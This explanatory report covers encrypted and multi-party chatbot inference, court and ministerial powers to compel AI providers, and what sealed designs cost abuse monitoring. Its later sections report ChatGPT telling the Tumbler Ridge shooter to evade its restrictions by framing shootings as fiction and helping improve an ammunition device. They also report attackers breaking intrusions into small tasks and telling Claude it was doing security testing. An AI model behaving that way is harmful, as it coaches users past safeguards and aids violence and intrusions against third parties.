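Most of the work in unencrypted inference is multiplying large tables of numbers. Smaller, non-linear steps come between these multiplications. Softmax turns scores into proportions using exponentials and division, activation functions shrink negative numbers, and normalization divides by a square root. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 encrypted systems and explains that under encryption, these smaller steps account for most of the work instead.

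Homomorphic encryption of this kind can only add and multiply, so researchers replace each non-linear function with a polynomial. A simple polynomial for the exponential function is

1 + *x* + *x*²/2 + *x*³/6

The cubic Taylor polynomial for *eˣ* gives 2.67 at *x* = 1, close to the true value of 2.72, but it gives 39 at *x* = 5, where the true value is 148. Covering a wider range takes a longer polynomial, with more multiplications in a row and therefore more bootstrapping. Language models need a wide range because a few of their internal numbers are far larger than the rest. Fan and colleagues reduce these outliers by putting a fixed, public prefix before the prompt and by adjusting the weights in advance to spread large values over many positions. They chose the polynomials' ranges by testing ordinary text, so an unusual prompt could still produce values outside them.

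In multi-party computation, neither server can tell from its share whether the hidden number is negative. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) uses function secret sharing to solve this. The servers add a random mask to the hidden number and reveal the total. If the number is 7 and the mask is 60, both see 67, from which they cannot work out the 7. Keys prepared in advance let each server look up its share of the right formula for that number without learning which formula it is. The servers can use each key only once, because reusing a mask would reveal the difference between two hidden numbers.

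These steps took up more than half the time in Sigma, the earlier system that Ma and colleagues improved. On BERT-base, a small model that classifies text, their changes cut the total time from 1.6 to 1.1 seconds. Softmax, activation and normalization accounted for 93 percent of the saving.

### How slow it is

The table compares recent results for 8-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3. The results come from Ma and colleagues; Fan and colleagues; *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026); and *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The ordinary time is estimated from how fast an A100's memory can supply the model's 16-bit weights.

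| Method | Task | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary inference | Write one token | One A100 | About 0.01 seconds |
| Homomorphic (Yu and colleagues) | Write one token | One A100 | 97 seconds |
| Homomorphic (Fan and colleagues) | Read a 128-token prompt | One H100 | 366 seconds |
| Homomorphic (You and colleagues) | Read a 128-token prompt | One RTX PRO 6000 | 85 seconds |
| Homomorphic (You and colleagues) | Read a 128-token prompt | Eight RTX PRO 6000s | 22 seconds |
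| Multi-party (Ma and colleagues) | Process 64 tokens | Two RTX PRO 6000s, one for each server | 10.6 seconds, plus 6.6 to prepare keys |

At 97 seconds per token, a 200-token reply would take more than five hours. A reply of about 900 tokens would still take more than a day, as replies did in experiments that Proton mentions in its description of Lumo.

Even the 97 seconds may be too low, because Yu and colleagues added up the times of separately measured steps instead of timing a complete run. The weights take up hundreds of gigabytes in the form this method needs, but the A100 has only 80 GB of memory, so a complete run might also spend time loading them. Bootstrapping accounts for about 60 percent of their total.

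The system built by You and colleagues ran only about four times as fast on eight cards as on one, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones. A specialized system called Sylph was slightly faster, taking 20 seconds on eight cards of the same type.

The methods also differ in how much data they move. With Yu and colleagues' settings, a 128-token prompt, or about a hundred words, would fill 16 full-size ciphertexts of about 10 MB each. The user would have to upload perhaps 160 MB, plus some reusable keys. The server's encrypted cache for 1,024 tokens takes up 17 GB, over a hundred times its normal size.

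Multi-party computation needs far more data. Ma and colleagues' 64-token run used up 160 GB of one-time keys, and the servers also have to exchange messages throughout the calculation. Das and colleagues report that the earlier Sigma system exchanged 12 to 19 GB of messages each time it ran a model with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The 10.6 seconds was also measured without a long-distance network between the servers, which independent companies would need. Ma and colleagues estimate that a realistic connection would raise the time for BERT-base from 1.1 to 9.9 seconds.

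Progress has still been fast. PUMA, a three-server system from 2023, needed 164 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model. BumbleBee, a two-party system published in 2025, needed 832 seconds but did not require a third server. NEXUS, a homomorphic system also from 2025, took 52 seconds per token when it processed 32 requests together, but about 28 minutes for a single request. On a single A100, You and colleagues cut the time for BERT-base from the ten minutes reported in 2025 to 25 seconds.

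These systems make different assumptions, so their times can't be used to rank them. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the systems they reviewed allowed a direct comparison. They put the overall slowdown at three to five orders of magnitude. They also found that the largest model under full encryption had stayed at 13 billion parameters since 2024, while ordinary models passed a trillion. They project that a 405-billion-parameter model would take between six minutes and 23 hours per token.

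Neither method is ready for a general chatbot. Classifying a short text is more realistic because BERT-base needs only one pass, which takes about five seconds on eight H100s with homomorphic encryption.

### Sending out only the easy arithmetic

*Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computationally heavy steps by leaving them to the user's client. The client hides its input under a random mask, the server does the multiplication, and the client removes the mask and computes the non-linear step itself.

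To hide 7, the client adds a mask of 60 and sends 67. The server multiplies by a model weight of 3 and returns 201, or 100 modulo 101. The client subtracts 3 × 60, which is 79 modulo 101, and gets 21. To do this, the client has to know 3 × 60. For a whole model, calculating the equivalent for each new mask would normally take as much computation as running the model. Merbaum and colleagues build each mask from a few pieces of a large public table. The result of applying the weights to each piece is calculated in advance, so the client only has to add up a few known results. The weights have to be public, which limits the method to open models.

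The server works at normal speed, but the client must wait for a reply at each multiplication. If a model had 80 layers with four exchanges in each, a user 10 milliseconds away would wait more than three seconds per token on network delay alone. Merbaum and colleagues therefore propose this mode for data centers, where a trusted GPU inside an enclave passes most of its work to untrusted GPUs nearby. In their test on a 72-billion-parameter model, the trusted side spent 19 to 27 milliseconds on each token, not counting the time to prepare masks. That is fast enough for a chatbot, but users would again have to trust an enclave.

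### What a court could get from the servers

With homomorphic encryption, users don't have to trust the server's hardware or its owner. The server handles the prompt only as ciphertext and never has the key, so neither a memory tap like the one in TEE.fail nor a complete recording of everything the server did would reveal the prompt. The protection depends on the difficulty of lattice problems, related to those behind the new post-quantum standards, and on the app that holds the key. Fan and colleagues assume the server computes correctly. A dishonest server could run a worse model and return a bad answer, but it still couldn't read the question.

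Multi-party computation is secure only while the servers keep their shares separate. If a court ordered both companies in the example to hand over their shares, anyone could add 40 and 68 and recover the 7. The companies can reduce this risk by deleting shares after each reply, but not if a court orders both to keep future shares. In Ma and colleagues' design, whoever prepares the one-time keys also knows the masks and could unmask the numbers with just one server's help.

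Adding servers can make a joint demand harder, but only if the servers are independent of one another. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tested protocols with up to 63 parties on 11 machines in Alibaba's cloud. That setup is sensible for measuring speed, but in a real service arranged the same way, one order to the cloud company could reach every share.

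### A safety verdict the provider can't read

Lumo's server can screen a prompt for abuse while answering it, but Proton can't read the saved chat afterward. A server that computes on encrypted data can't read the prompt even while answering it.

The provider could still run a safety classifier on the encrypted prompt, but the verdict would also be encrypted, and only the user would have the key. With multi-party computation, the verdict would be split between two servers, each of which would see only a random number. The provider learns the verdict only if the protocol reveals it, for example by having the servers combine their shares of the verdict alone, or by having the user's device decrypt it and send it back. With the second method, a user who controls the device could change the app to report that every prompt is safe.

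Ma and colleagues acknowledge that efficient private inference may make abuse harder to prevent. They suggest that providers verify users' identities, limit each person's use, and check the model's output where the system deliberately reveals it, which in a private chatbot would normally be on the user's own device.

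## What governments can still compel

Subpoenas and warrants obtain records that already exist. If a provider has no readable record of a conversation, investigators may seek an order requiring it to change its system to capture future ones. A court or minister could order the provider to start logging, ship altered software, hand over its signing keys or give agents access to its machines. No government is publicly known to have done any of this to a private AI service, although the 2025 preservation order against OpenAI came close to an order to log. Many such orders would be secret, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that none exist.

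### Laws that reach beyond existing records

In the United States, the All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions," as quoted in a government filing reprinted in HackerNoon's *The All Writs Act and the San Bernardino iPhone Case*. In 1977 the Supreme Court used the act to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how much helping would burden the company, and whether investigators needed its help.

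The Wiretap Act requires providers to give technical assistance with an approved interception, but with minimal interference to the service. In 2003 a federal appeals court applied that limit to rule against the FBI's use of a car's built-in assistance system to listen to its occupants, because the listening disabled the emergency service the customer was paying for. An AI provider could argue that breaking a private chat mode also destroys the service, but courts have yet to consider this.

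The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) separately requires companies to assist with surveillance, under orders that a special court supervises in secret. In 2024 Congress expanded the part of the Act that targets foreigners abroad so that it also covers companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which could include the owner of a data center.

In Britain, a minister can act more directly by issuing a technical capability notice under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The notice requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators, though agencies still need a warrant to obtain anyone's data. The Act covers signals passing between "a person and a thing", so it probably applies to chatbots more easily than the American Stored Communications Act does.

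The European Union has no equivalent, and most surveillance powers belong to its member states. Since August 2026, an EU regulation has let authorities in one member state order certain providers in another to preserve or produce stored data, but it doesn't require anyone to decrypt that data. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian demand that would have weakened encryption for all of Telegram's users. Britain and every EU member belong to the convention that the court applies.

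| Order | United States | Britain | European Union | Tried on an AI service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start logging | Wiretap Act, FISA, or a preservation order in a lawsuit | Capability notice and interception warrant | National interception laws | Partly, against OpenAI in 2025 |
| Ship altered software | All Writs Act, perhaps FISA | Capability notice or official hacking warrant | National hacking laws | No public case |
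| Surrender signing keys | All Writs Act, perhaps FISA; doubtful for chip makers | Capability notice; doubtful for chip makers | National seizure laws | No public case |
| Give access to machines | Search warrant or FISA | Official hacking warrant | National search and hacking laws | No public case |

The table lists possible legal grounds. Courts have tested few of them on systems designed to keep the provider out.

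### Orders to start logging

In a US civil case, *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a magistrate judge ordered a service that kept no logs to start saving them. Film studios were suing TorrentSpy, a search site for pirated films, and wanted records of what its visitors had requested, but the site had logging turned off. The judge held that the data counted as stored information while it was in the server's working memory, so the site had to preserve it, with visitors' network addresses masked.

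A litigant could cite that ruling against an AI provider with zero retention. The provider could answer that prompts stay in memory more briefly and reveal far more than requests for film files, so recording them would be disproportionate. The order against OpenAI didn't settle this, because it covered only data that the company would otherwise have deleted.

European authorities have ordered encrypted email services to collect data on individual customers. In 2020 a court in Cologne made the German company Tutanota copy new, unencrypted messages arriving in one account before it encrypted them with the customer's key. In 2021 Swiss authorities made Proton log the IP address of a French climate activist, which it didn't normally keep. Proton's chatbot, Lumo, decrypts prompts on its server, so a similar change could let Proton copy new chats there without exposing the encrypted history.

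Enclaves make it harder for governments to compel a provider to log conversations. To comply, the provider would have to add code that copies prompts, which would change the enclave's measurement, a hash of its software that users' devices check.

### The FBI's demand for altered iPhone software

On December 2, 2015, attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI seized an iPhone belonging to one of them, Syed Rizwan Farook, but couldn't safely guess its numeric passcode because the phone imposed delays after failed attempts and could erase its data after 10 of them. The FBI couldn't remove these protections with its own software because iPhones accept only system software that Apple has signed.

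On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym of the US District Court for the Central District of California signed the *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search*. It required Apple to disable the phone's erase function, let the FBI submit passcodes electronically and remove the software delays between attempts. Apple could do this with a signed file that contained the phone's unique identifier, so it would run only on that phone. The file would load into working memory and leave the stored data unchanged. Apple could keep the phone on its premises while agents tested passcodes remotely. It could also suggest another method, and it had five business days to object that the work was unreasonably burdensome.

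The phone's hardware needs about 80 milliseconds to check each guess. Without the other protections, trying every four-digit passcode would take

10,000 × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. A six-digit passcode would take up to 22 hours.

AFP's *US escalates fight with Apple over iPhone in attacks probe* (2016) reports that the White House said the order would affect "this one device". Apple and many others in the industry feared broader demands would follow. Apple asked the court to cancel the order.

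On February 29, a magistrate judge in New York rejected a similar request in another case, holding that the All Writs Act didn't authorize an order making Apple bypass a phone's passcode (Orenstein, 2016, *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc*). The ruling relied partly on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994 to make telephone carriers build in wiretap access. CALEA didn't authorize orders like the ones against Apple, and on this view, courts can't use a general statute to supply a power that Congress left out of a specific one. Motherboard reported that Apple also used this reasoning in California.

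No higher court ruled on either dispute. The government appealed the New York decision, then reported on April 22 that someone had provided the passcode, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc*. In California, the FBI used an outside company's method to get into Farook's phone in late March and dropped its demand. The Hill's *FBI didn’t make false statements about unlocking San Bernardino iPhone* puts the price of that method at $900,000.

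The FBI had been closer to that solution than its leaders knew. The Justice Department Inspector General's *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018) found that the head of one FBI hacking unit, who knew one vendor was almost 90 percent of the way to a solution, began contacting vendors only after a February 11 meeting. The same official told investigators that the head of the unit trying to unlock the phone "was definitely not happy" when the case against Apple ended.

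EFF (2018) took the inspector general's report as support for its suspicion that the FBI wanted a legal precedent more than the phone's contents. The report contains some evidence that this was true of one official. But the inspector general mainly blamed poor communication, and found that FBI leaders had told Congress what they believed to be true. A provider facing an All Writs Act order can still use the report to ask whether agents have exhausted ways into the suspect's own device.

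Prosecutors would have a better argument against an AI company than against Apple in one respect. Apple had already sold Farook's phone, but an AI provider runs the servers that answer every prompt, much as the telephone company in the 1977 case ran its lines. However, the FBI could promise to confine Apple's file to one phone. It couldn't easily promise the same with a service that hides which user is behind each request, because altered software on the servers would also capture other users' chats.

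European police have altered software without the provider's help. In 2020 French investigators got into a server used by EncroChat, which sold encrypted phones, and sent the phones code that copied users' messages. They had a judge's authorization, and the operation reached tens of thousands of people in many countries.

### Signing keys and access to machines

A government that obtained the right key could make altered software look genuine without help from the provider's engineers. It could use the provider's signing key to authenticate an altered app, or a chip maker's attestation key to certify an ordinary server as an enclave, as in the TEE.fail attack.

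The best-known American demand for a company's private keys involved Lavabit, an encrypted email service used by the National Security Agency leaker Edward Snowden. In 2013 the FBI sought the keys protecting the service's web traffic, which would have let it read other customers' traffic too. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, first handed them over printed in tiny type. After a judge imposed a fine of $5,000 a day, he supplied usable copies and closed the company. An appeals court upheld the penalty in 2014 but didn't decide whether the government could demand such keys, because Levison hadn't properly raised that objection in the lower court.

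Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so a US court could order them to appear. But a chip maker has less connection to a particular chat than Apple had to Farook's phone, and handing over an attestation key would endanger every bank, hospital and government office that relies on it. Both facts would count heavily against an order under the All Writs Act. British capability notices apply to telecommunications and postal operators, a category that poorly describes a company that only makes processors.

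Government agents with access to the data center wouldn't need a key from anyone. They could tap a server's memory or exploit a flaw in the chip, although they would have to compromise many machines to follow one user of Incognito Chat.

### How a log exposes a secret order

Farook's phone would have accepted any system software with Apple's signature. When a private AI service has a transparency log, the user's device also requires the software's measurement to be on a public list. If a court secretly ordered Meta to copy one Incognito Chat user's chats, Meta could try to comply in several ways.

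- If it runs the copying software without adding it to the log, users' phones refuse to connect and the order fails.
- If it adds the software to the log, the phones connect, but researchers can see a new entry. A gag order could stop Meta from explaining the entry, but not hide it. The copying code might still escape notice inside a routine update, especially since Meta doesn't publish all its source code.
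- Meta could change the phone app so that it skips the check. The server log wouldn't reveal this. App stores normally send the same version to everyone, so a researcher might find the change, but an app altered for one person would be much harder to detect.
- Meta could seek help from Cloudflare, which signs the log's entries. If Cloudflare signed the altered software's measurement and left it off the public list, phones would accept it.

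Cloudflare is also an American company, so a court might order it to cooperate. Because the entries have sequence numbers, Cloudflare would have to either skip a number, which would leave a visible gap, or use the same number for two different entries. The targeted user could detect the duplicate by comparing the report saved by WhatsApp with the public list, but few people would check.

Outside witnesses make such cooperation harder to hide. If a device accepts a log only after several independent organizations have confirmed its contents, adding a secret entry takes help from enough of them to meet the device's requirement. Organizations in different countries would be hardest to compel together. To single out one user, the court would probably also need the relay company, since Meta can't tell which user sent a request. Each additional company may challenge the order.

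A transparency log can't stop a government that is willing to act openly. The provider may then withdraw the protection altogether, as Apple did in Britain during its dispute with the government.

### Britain's order against Apple's encrypted backups

Apple's iCloud service stores backups, photos and notes from people's devices. By default, Apple holds the encryption keys, so it can decrypt this data in response to a warrant. With an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection, only the user's devices hold the keys to most of this data. Chatbots with encrypted histories use much the same design.

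In January 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, served Apple with a technical capability notice. The Washington Post revealed it on February 7. FIPR (2025), a British internet policy group, described it as a blanket order covering Apple's users worldwide. Computer Weekly later reported that, according to a tribunal document, the order applied to all iCloud data, not only data under the optional setting. That document rested on "assumed facts", so it doesn't prove what the order contained.

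Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users on February 24. In The Record's *Apple launches new legal challenge against UK over iCloud access*, Alexander Martin judged that Apple had effectively complied by doing so. Apple can still unlock the data of people in Britain who don't have the setting. It hasn't built a backdoor into the stronger encryption it offers elsewhere.

The order also caused a dispute with the US government, partly because it reportedly covered Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times later reported a second order, issued in September. Privacy International's *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* says it reportedly applied only to British users. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases about surveillance,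 dismissed Apple's original challenge that October because circumstances had changed. Apple brought another challenge in July 2026.

For almost two years the British government refused to confirm that any notice existed. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that recipients of these notices are under gagging orders. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the vice president and attorney general but had barred the company from giving Congress details.

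On November 19, 2026, the tribunal publicly confirmed that Apple had received a notice. According to *Julian Milford KC, Christopher Knight KC and Raphael Hogarth in Apple case* (Crane, 2026), the tribunal held that the government had failed to show that confirmation would harm national security. The judges inferred that officials had authorized briefings to the press and found that anyone with a passing interest already knew about the notice. The notice's contents remain secret.

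The three judges haven't yet decided whether the notice is lawful, and both sides expect a hearing on that in the first half of 2027 (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that Apple questions whether the Act lets ministers regulate the privacy services a company offers, and whether the notice interferes with people's rights more than necessary. On November 21, new users in Britain still couldn't turn the setting on. Existing users will have to turn it off, but Apple hadn't set a deadline.

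*UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) quotes a government statement that the notice "simply requires" Apple to maintain its ability to help police. If the tribunal accepts that reading, ministers could make the same argument to a company planning to offer encrypted chatbot histories in Britain. The dispute may already affect people who run models locally, because some iPhone apps include saved chats in iCloud backups.

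### What remains available

Even if all these orders fail, investigators can usually turn to several other sources.

- **Account and payment data:** A paid service usually has a name, an email address and a billing history, even if it can't link them to individual requests.
- **Metadata:** Connection records can show that someone used a private chatbot on a certain night, though not what they asked.
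- **Connected services:** Besides search queries and calendar entries, an assistant that books a flight leaves a record with the airline.
- **The user's device:** Besides saved chats and keys, it may contain screenshots or documents the user copied from a reply. In Britain, police with the necessary permission can order someone to surrender a password, and refusal can bring up to two years in prison, or five in some cases.
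- **The user's testimony:** A civil opponent can question the user, and also any friend to whom the user described the chat.

### One conversation under five designs

Suppose a bookkeeper in Ohio asks a chatbot how to backdate invoices. Two months later the employer sues over $40,000 in missing money, and police open a criminal case. An intelligence agency gets a FISA order because it suspects the money went to a foreign government. The bookkeeper didn't use web search and hasn't deleted anything, and nobody was monitoring the chat.

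| Design | Employer in the lawsuit | Police with a warrant | Intelligence agency with a FISA order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retention | The full chat, from the bookkeeper | The full chat and account records, from the provider | The same as police; new chats as they happen |
| Zero retention, through another company's app | Any copy that company or the bookkeeper kept | The same copies; the provider's usage records | The same as police; new chats if it can make the provider log them |
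| Local model | Any history saved on the laptop | The same history if they can unlock the laptop; any readable backup | The same as police; saved and new chats if it hacks the laptop |
| Enclave service that stores nothing | No saved chat; perhaps connection records | Connection records; any report saved on the phone | The same as police; new chats if it compromises the phone or enclave |
| Encrypted history | The full chat, if the bookkeeper can open it | Ciphertext and account records; the full chat if they unlock a device | The same as police; saved chats if it hacks a device |

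The employer can also ask about the chat in a deposition under every design.

Encrypting chat history protects users more against police than against an employer, because police must then get into a device to read what the provider would otherwise have handed over. An intelligence agency gains the most from extra time, because it can prepare for the next conversation even when the old one is gone. If it lawfully recorded the encrypted traffic at the time of the original chat, it might also be able to read that chat once someone breaks the key exchange.

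### The "going dark" argument

Police use "going dark" to describe losing access to evidence that a court would allow them to collect. Christakis and Swire explain why chatbots might change the old "going dark" argument about encrypted messaging. A messaging company carries conversations between other people, but an AI company operates one side of the conversation. A government would be asking the AI company to keep the ability to read how people use its own product. With an enclave, the company also generates replies that it can't inspect.

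The British government spokesperson quoted by Martin points out that a judge can authorize a search of a criminal's home, car or parcel, and argues that the same should apply online. Chats have already become evidence in serious cases, including Tumbler Ridge. Investigators also have fewer alternative sources of evidence for chatbot conversations than for encrypted messages. When two suspects message each other, police can seize either phone, persuade one of them to cooperate, or use metadata to learn who knows whom. With a chatbot, there is no second person who could cooperate or be identified through metadata.

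Christakis and Swire also give the case for treating chatbots like any other encrypted service, which is that users have chosen protection the company is free to offer, and that chatbots with logs the company can read remain on the market. Swire and two coauthors argue that police now have a "Golden Age of Surveillance", with location records, facial recognition, social networks and cloud backups that earlier investigators lacked. Police who lose access to one kind of chat log still have most of that evidence. Chat logs are also a recent source, though they partly replace search histories that police used before.

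Keeping every conversation readable also exposes people whom police have no reason to investigate. Criminals and foreign spies can exploit the same access that investigators use. In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information collected under court-ordered surveillance.

Denying police access through the provider can also weaken security. Agencies may rely more on hacking suspects' devices, which gives them a reason to keep software flaws secret instead of having them fixed. Two senior technical officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, made this point in a 2018 essay, according to The Record.

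A targeted order is therefore easier to justify than a requirement to keep all chats readable. A judge can weigh the intrusion against one suspect's conduct, while a general requirement weakens protection for millions of people before anyone has shown a reason to suspect them. But a targeted order helps police only if the system allows targeted interception, and services such as Incognito Chat are designed to prevent it.

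Companies may also give up encryption without an order. On May 8, 2026, days before announcing Incognito Chat, Meta ended optional end-to-end encryption for Instagram's direct messages. Meta said few people had used the feature. Christakis and Swire note that some observers instead suspected pressure from police and child-safety groups.

### Proposals to make providers keep logs

A legislature could avoid these separate fights by requiring every AI provider to keep conversations in readable form. Recent American chatbot legislation has mostly had other aims. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies common rules on telling users they are talking to AI, protecting minors, responding to crises and preventing chatbots from posing as licensed professionals, but doesn't list log retention among them.

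Many of the state proposals on data would give police less to collect. Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) describes measures such as collecting less data, encrypting it, and banning the sale of chat logs. A state could still require companies to retain data, but that would conflict with this approach.

The EU's AI Act requires logging for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Once the rules for these systems apply, providers must keep any automatically generated event logs they control for at least six months. The logging rule is meant to make a system's operation traceable, and it doesn't oblige providers to save conversations from every general chatbot.

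European courts would probably resist a law requiring AI companies to keep the text of everyone's chats. The EU's highest court has repeatedly rejected laws requiring telephone and internet companies to keep everyone's metadata to fight ordinary crime, though it allows temporary retention during a serious threat to national security. Keeping the text of chats would intrude much further. Britain can order telecommunications companies to retain metadata for up to a year, but that power doesn't cover content.

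In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) favors refining existing law over replacing it, and wants legal limits and technical protections to work together. A mandate to keep readable logs would rule out those technical protections for cloud chatbots, but would have little effect on someone who had already downloaded a model and used it offline.

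## What abuse monitoring and safety oversight lose

Providers read chat logs to find dangerous users and to work out why a model behaved badly. They have little material for this work when a system is designed to leave nothing for a court to demand.

### From a flagged message to a police report

When a user uploads an image, an ordinary provider's software computes a hash of it and checks it against a database of hashes of known child sexual abuse images. This kind of hash changes little when someone crops or resizes the picture, unlike the hashes that identify enclave software. For text and uncatalogued images, the provider uses classifiers, models trained to estimate how likely a message is to involve violence, weapons or another forbidden subject. The provider chooses the score at which a classifier flags a message.

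Most flags are false alarms because dangerous users are rare. Suppose a service handles a billion messages a day, and 1,000 of them come from people planning violence. If the classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest, it produces 900 correct flags and about a million false ones. At one minute per flag, the provider would need over 2,000 people to read them all.

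Looking at accounts instead of single messages removes many of these errors. At the same error rate, an innocent user who sends 200 messages a month has an 18 percent chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 0.1 percent chance of three or more. These figures hold only if the errors are independent. A crime novelist's chapters may all trigger the classifier, so a human reviewer still has to read the conversation. Providers can also compare payment cards, phone numbers and devices to find one person behind several accounts.

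A reviewer who confirms a violation can have the account closed. If the user has made a threat, US law generally lets the provider decide whether to tell the police. OpenAI allows disclosure without legal process if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury, a standard similar to the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act. But when an American provider knows of child abuse material, a federal statute requires it to report the material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police.

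### How much monitoring catches

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), compared with 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). Many of the account holders were probably not dangerous, since the total includes bans for any breach of the company's terms, such as using Claude from an unsupported country. Of 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, 42,000 succeeded, which is more than one in ten, up from about one in 24 in late 2024.

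In the same six months, Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports. Of these, 12,614 came from matching known images and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives a total of 126,597 reports for the period. Neither total is a count of offenders. OpenAI says it may file several reports about one user or image, and that it counts follow-up reports too.

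Meta's Incognito Chat accepts only text, so the image matches that make up 84 percent of Anthropic's reports couldn't arise there. The other 193 reports presumably depend much more on what people write, so the provider of a sealed chatbot would probably miss cases like them. These reports are few, but they are the most likely to involve a child in immediate danger.

Much less public data exists on threats of violence. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests from governments in the first half of 2026, up from 10 in the previous six months, when it disclosed data in response to one. In all these cases, officials approached the company. Christakis's *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* found that when a company approaches the police, the criteria, numbers and error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public. Nobody outside the companies can therefore estimate how many attacks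 their referrals have prevented, or how many a sealed design would fail to prevent.

### Misuse that only a pattern reveals

In February 2026 OpenAI described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user had also asked it to edit status reports. That request looked routine, but the reports described covert influence operations against opponents in China and abroad. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI took them as evidence of a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. If OpenAI had kept no readable record of the conversations, it could not have used the reports to uncover that effort.

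Attackers also deliberately split up their work. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding tool against about 30 organizations. The hackers broke the intrusions into small technical tasks and told Claude it was doing legitimate security testing, so that no single request gave away the plan. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned the accounts and notified the affected organizations.

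Anthropic later studied 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. *67% of Banned Accounts Used AI for Cyberattacks, Says Anthropic* (Jengar, 2026) reports that 560 of them had used AI to prepare cyberattacks, for example by writing malware. The headline is misleading, because 832 is a tiny fraction of the accounts Anthropic bans. But the study is an example of the research that stored conversations make possible, and it helps explain why Anthropic has a 30-day retention rule for its most capable models.

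### The Tumbler Ridge account

After OpenAI's software flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, human reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning".

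Some OpenAI staff disagreed with that decision. Owen and Hayes (2026), two McGill University researchers, say in their memo to the Canadian government, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, that the software flagged the conversations several times and that employees debated a referral before the company's leaders decided against it. Engadget's *Canadian government demands safety changes from OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some employees had urged those leaders to notify the police.

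After the ban, the shooter used ChatGPT through a second account, which OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return had missed. On February 10, 2026, the shooter killed her mother and brother at home, and then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school.

The model's own safeguards also seem to have failed. According to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT advised the shooter to get around its restrictions by presenting mass shootings as fiction. It also reportedly called a 3D-printed ammunition device "super cute" and later suggested how to make it work better.

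O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had since made its referral criteria more flexible, because someone planning an attack may never mention the target, means and timing in a chat. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the same account. Altman later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon also wanted OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to send it to the Canadian police. OpenAI could do that only for conversations it still had. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, saw a more basic gap in proposals to restrict who may use chatbots, which would still not specify what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behavior.

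In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had the conversations and chose not to call the police. Privacy advocates can fairly say that readable logs saved nobody, so the case is poor evidence that monitoring works. It is better evidence that monitoring gives a company a chance to act. On a sealed service, employees would have had no conversations to debate, and OpenAI could not have changed its criteria for calling the police in response to them. Nobody knows whether a call in June 2025 would have prevented the attack.

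### The cost of watching

On April 3, 2026, RAID, an elite French police unit, arrested a 37-year-old man in Strasbourg who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. Particle News reports that the FBI had alerted France through a government portal for illegal online content. OpenAI was probably the FBI's source, since Christakis treats the case as a referral by the provider. Police found no weapon in the man's home, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions. He had a history of psychiatric problems, and the authorities had him hospitalized against his will.

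Sending armed police is a frightening and risky way to reach someone who is ill, even if a defender of the referral could say that it got a man in crisis into treatment before he obtained a gun. He had committed no offense that prosecutors were willing to pursue. A provider that loosens its referral criteria to avoid another Tumbler Ridge will send police to more people like him.

Referral worked much better in the Palm Beach County case. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) records that OpenAI's automated system detected the threats and that the report to the FBI plausibly prevented harm. The user's repeated, detailed plans gave reviewers far more evidence than one question about a gun.

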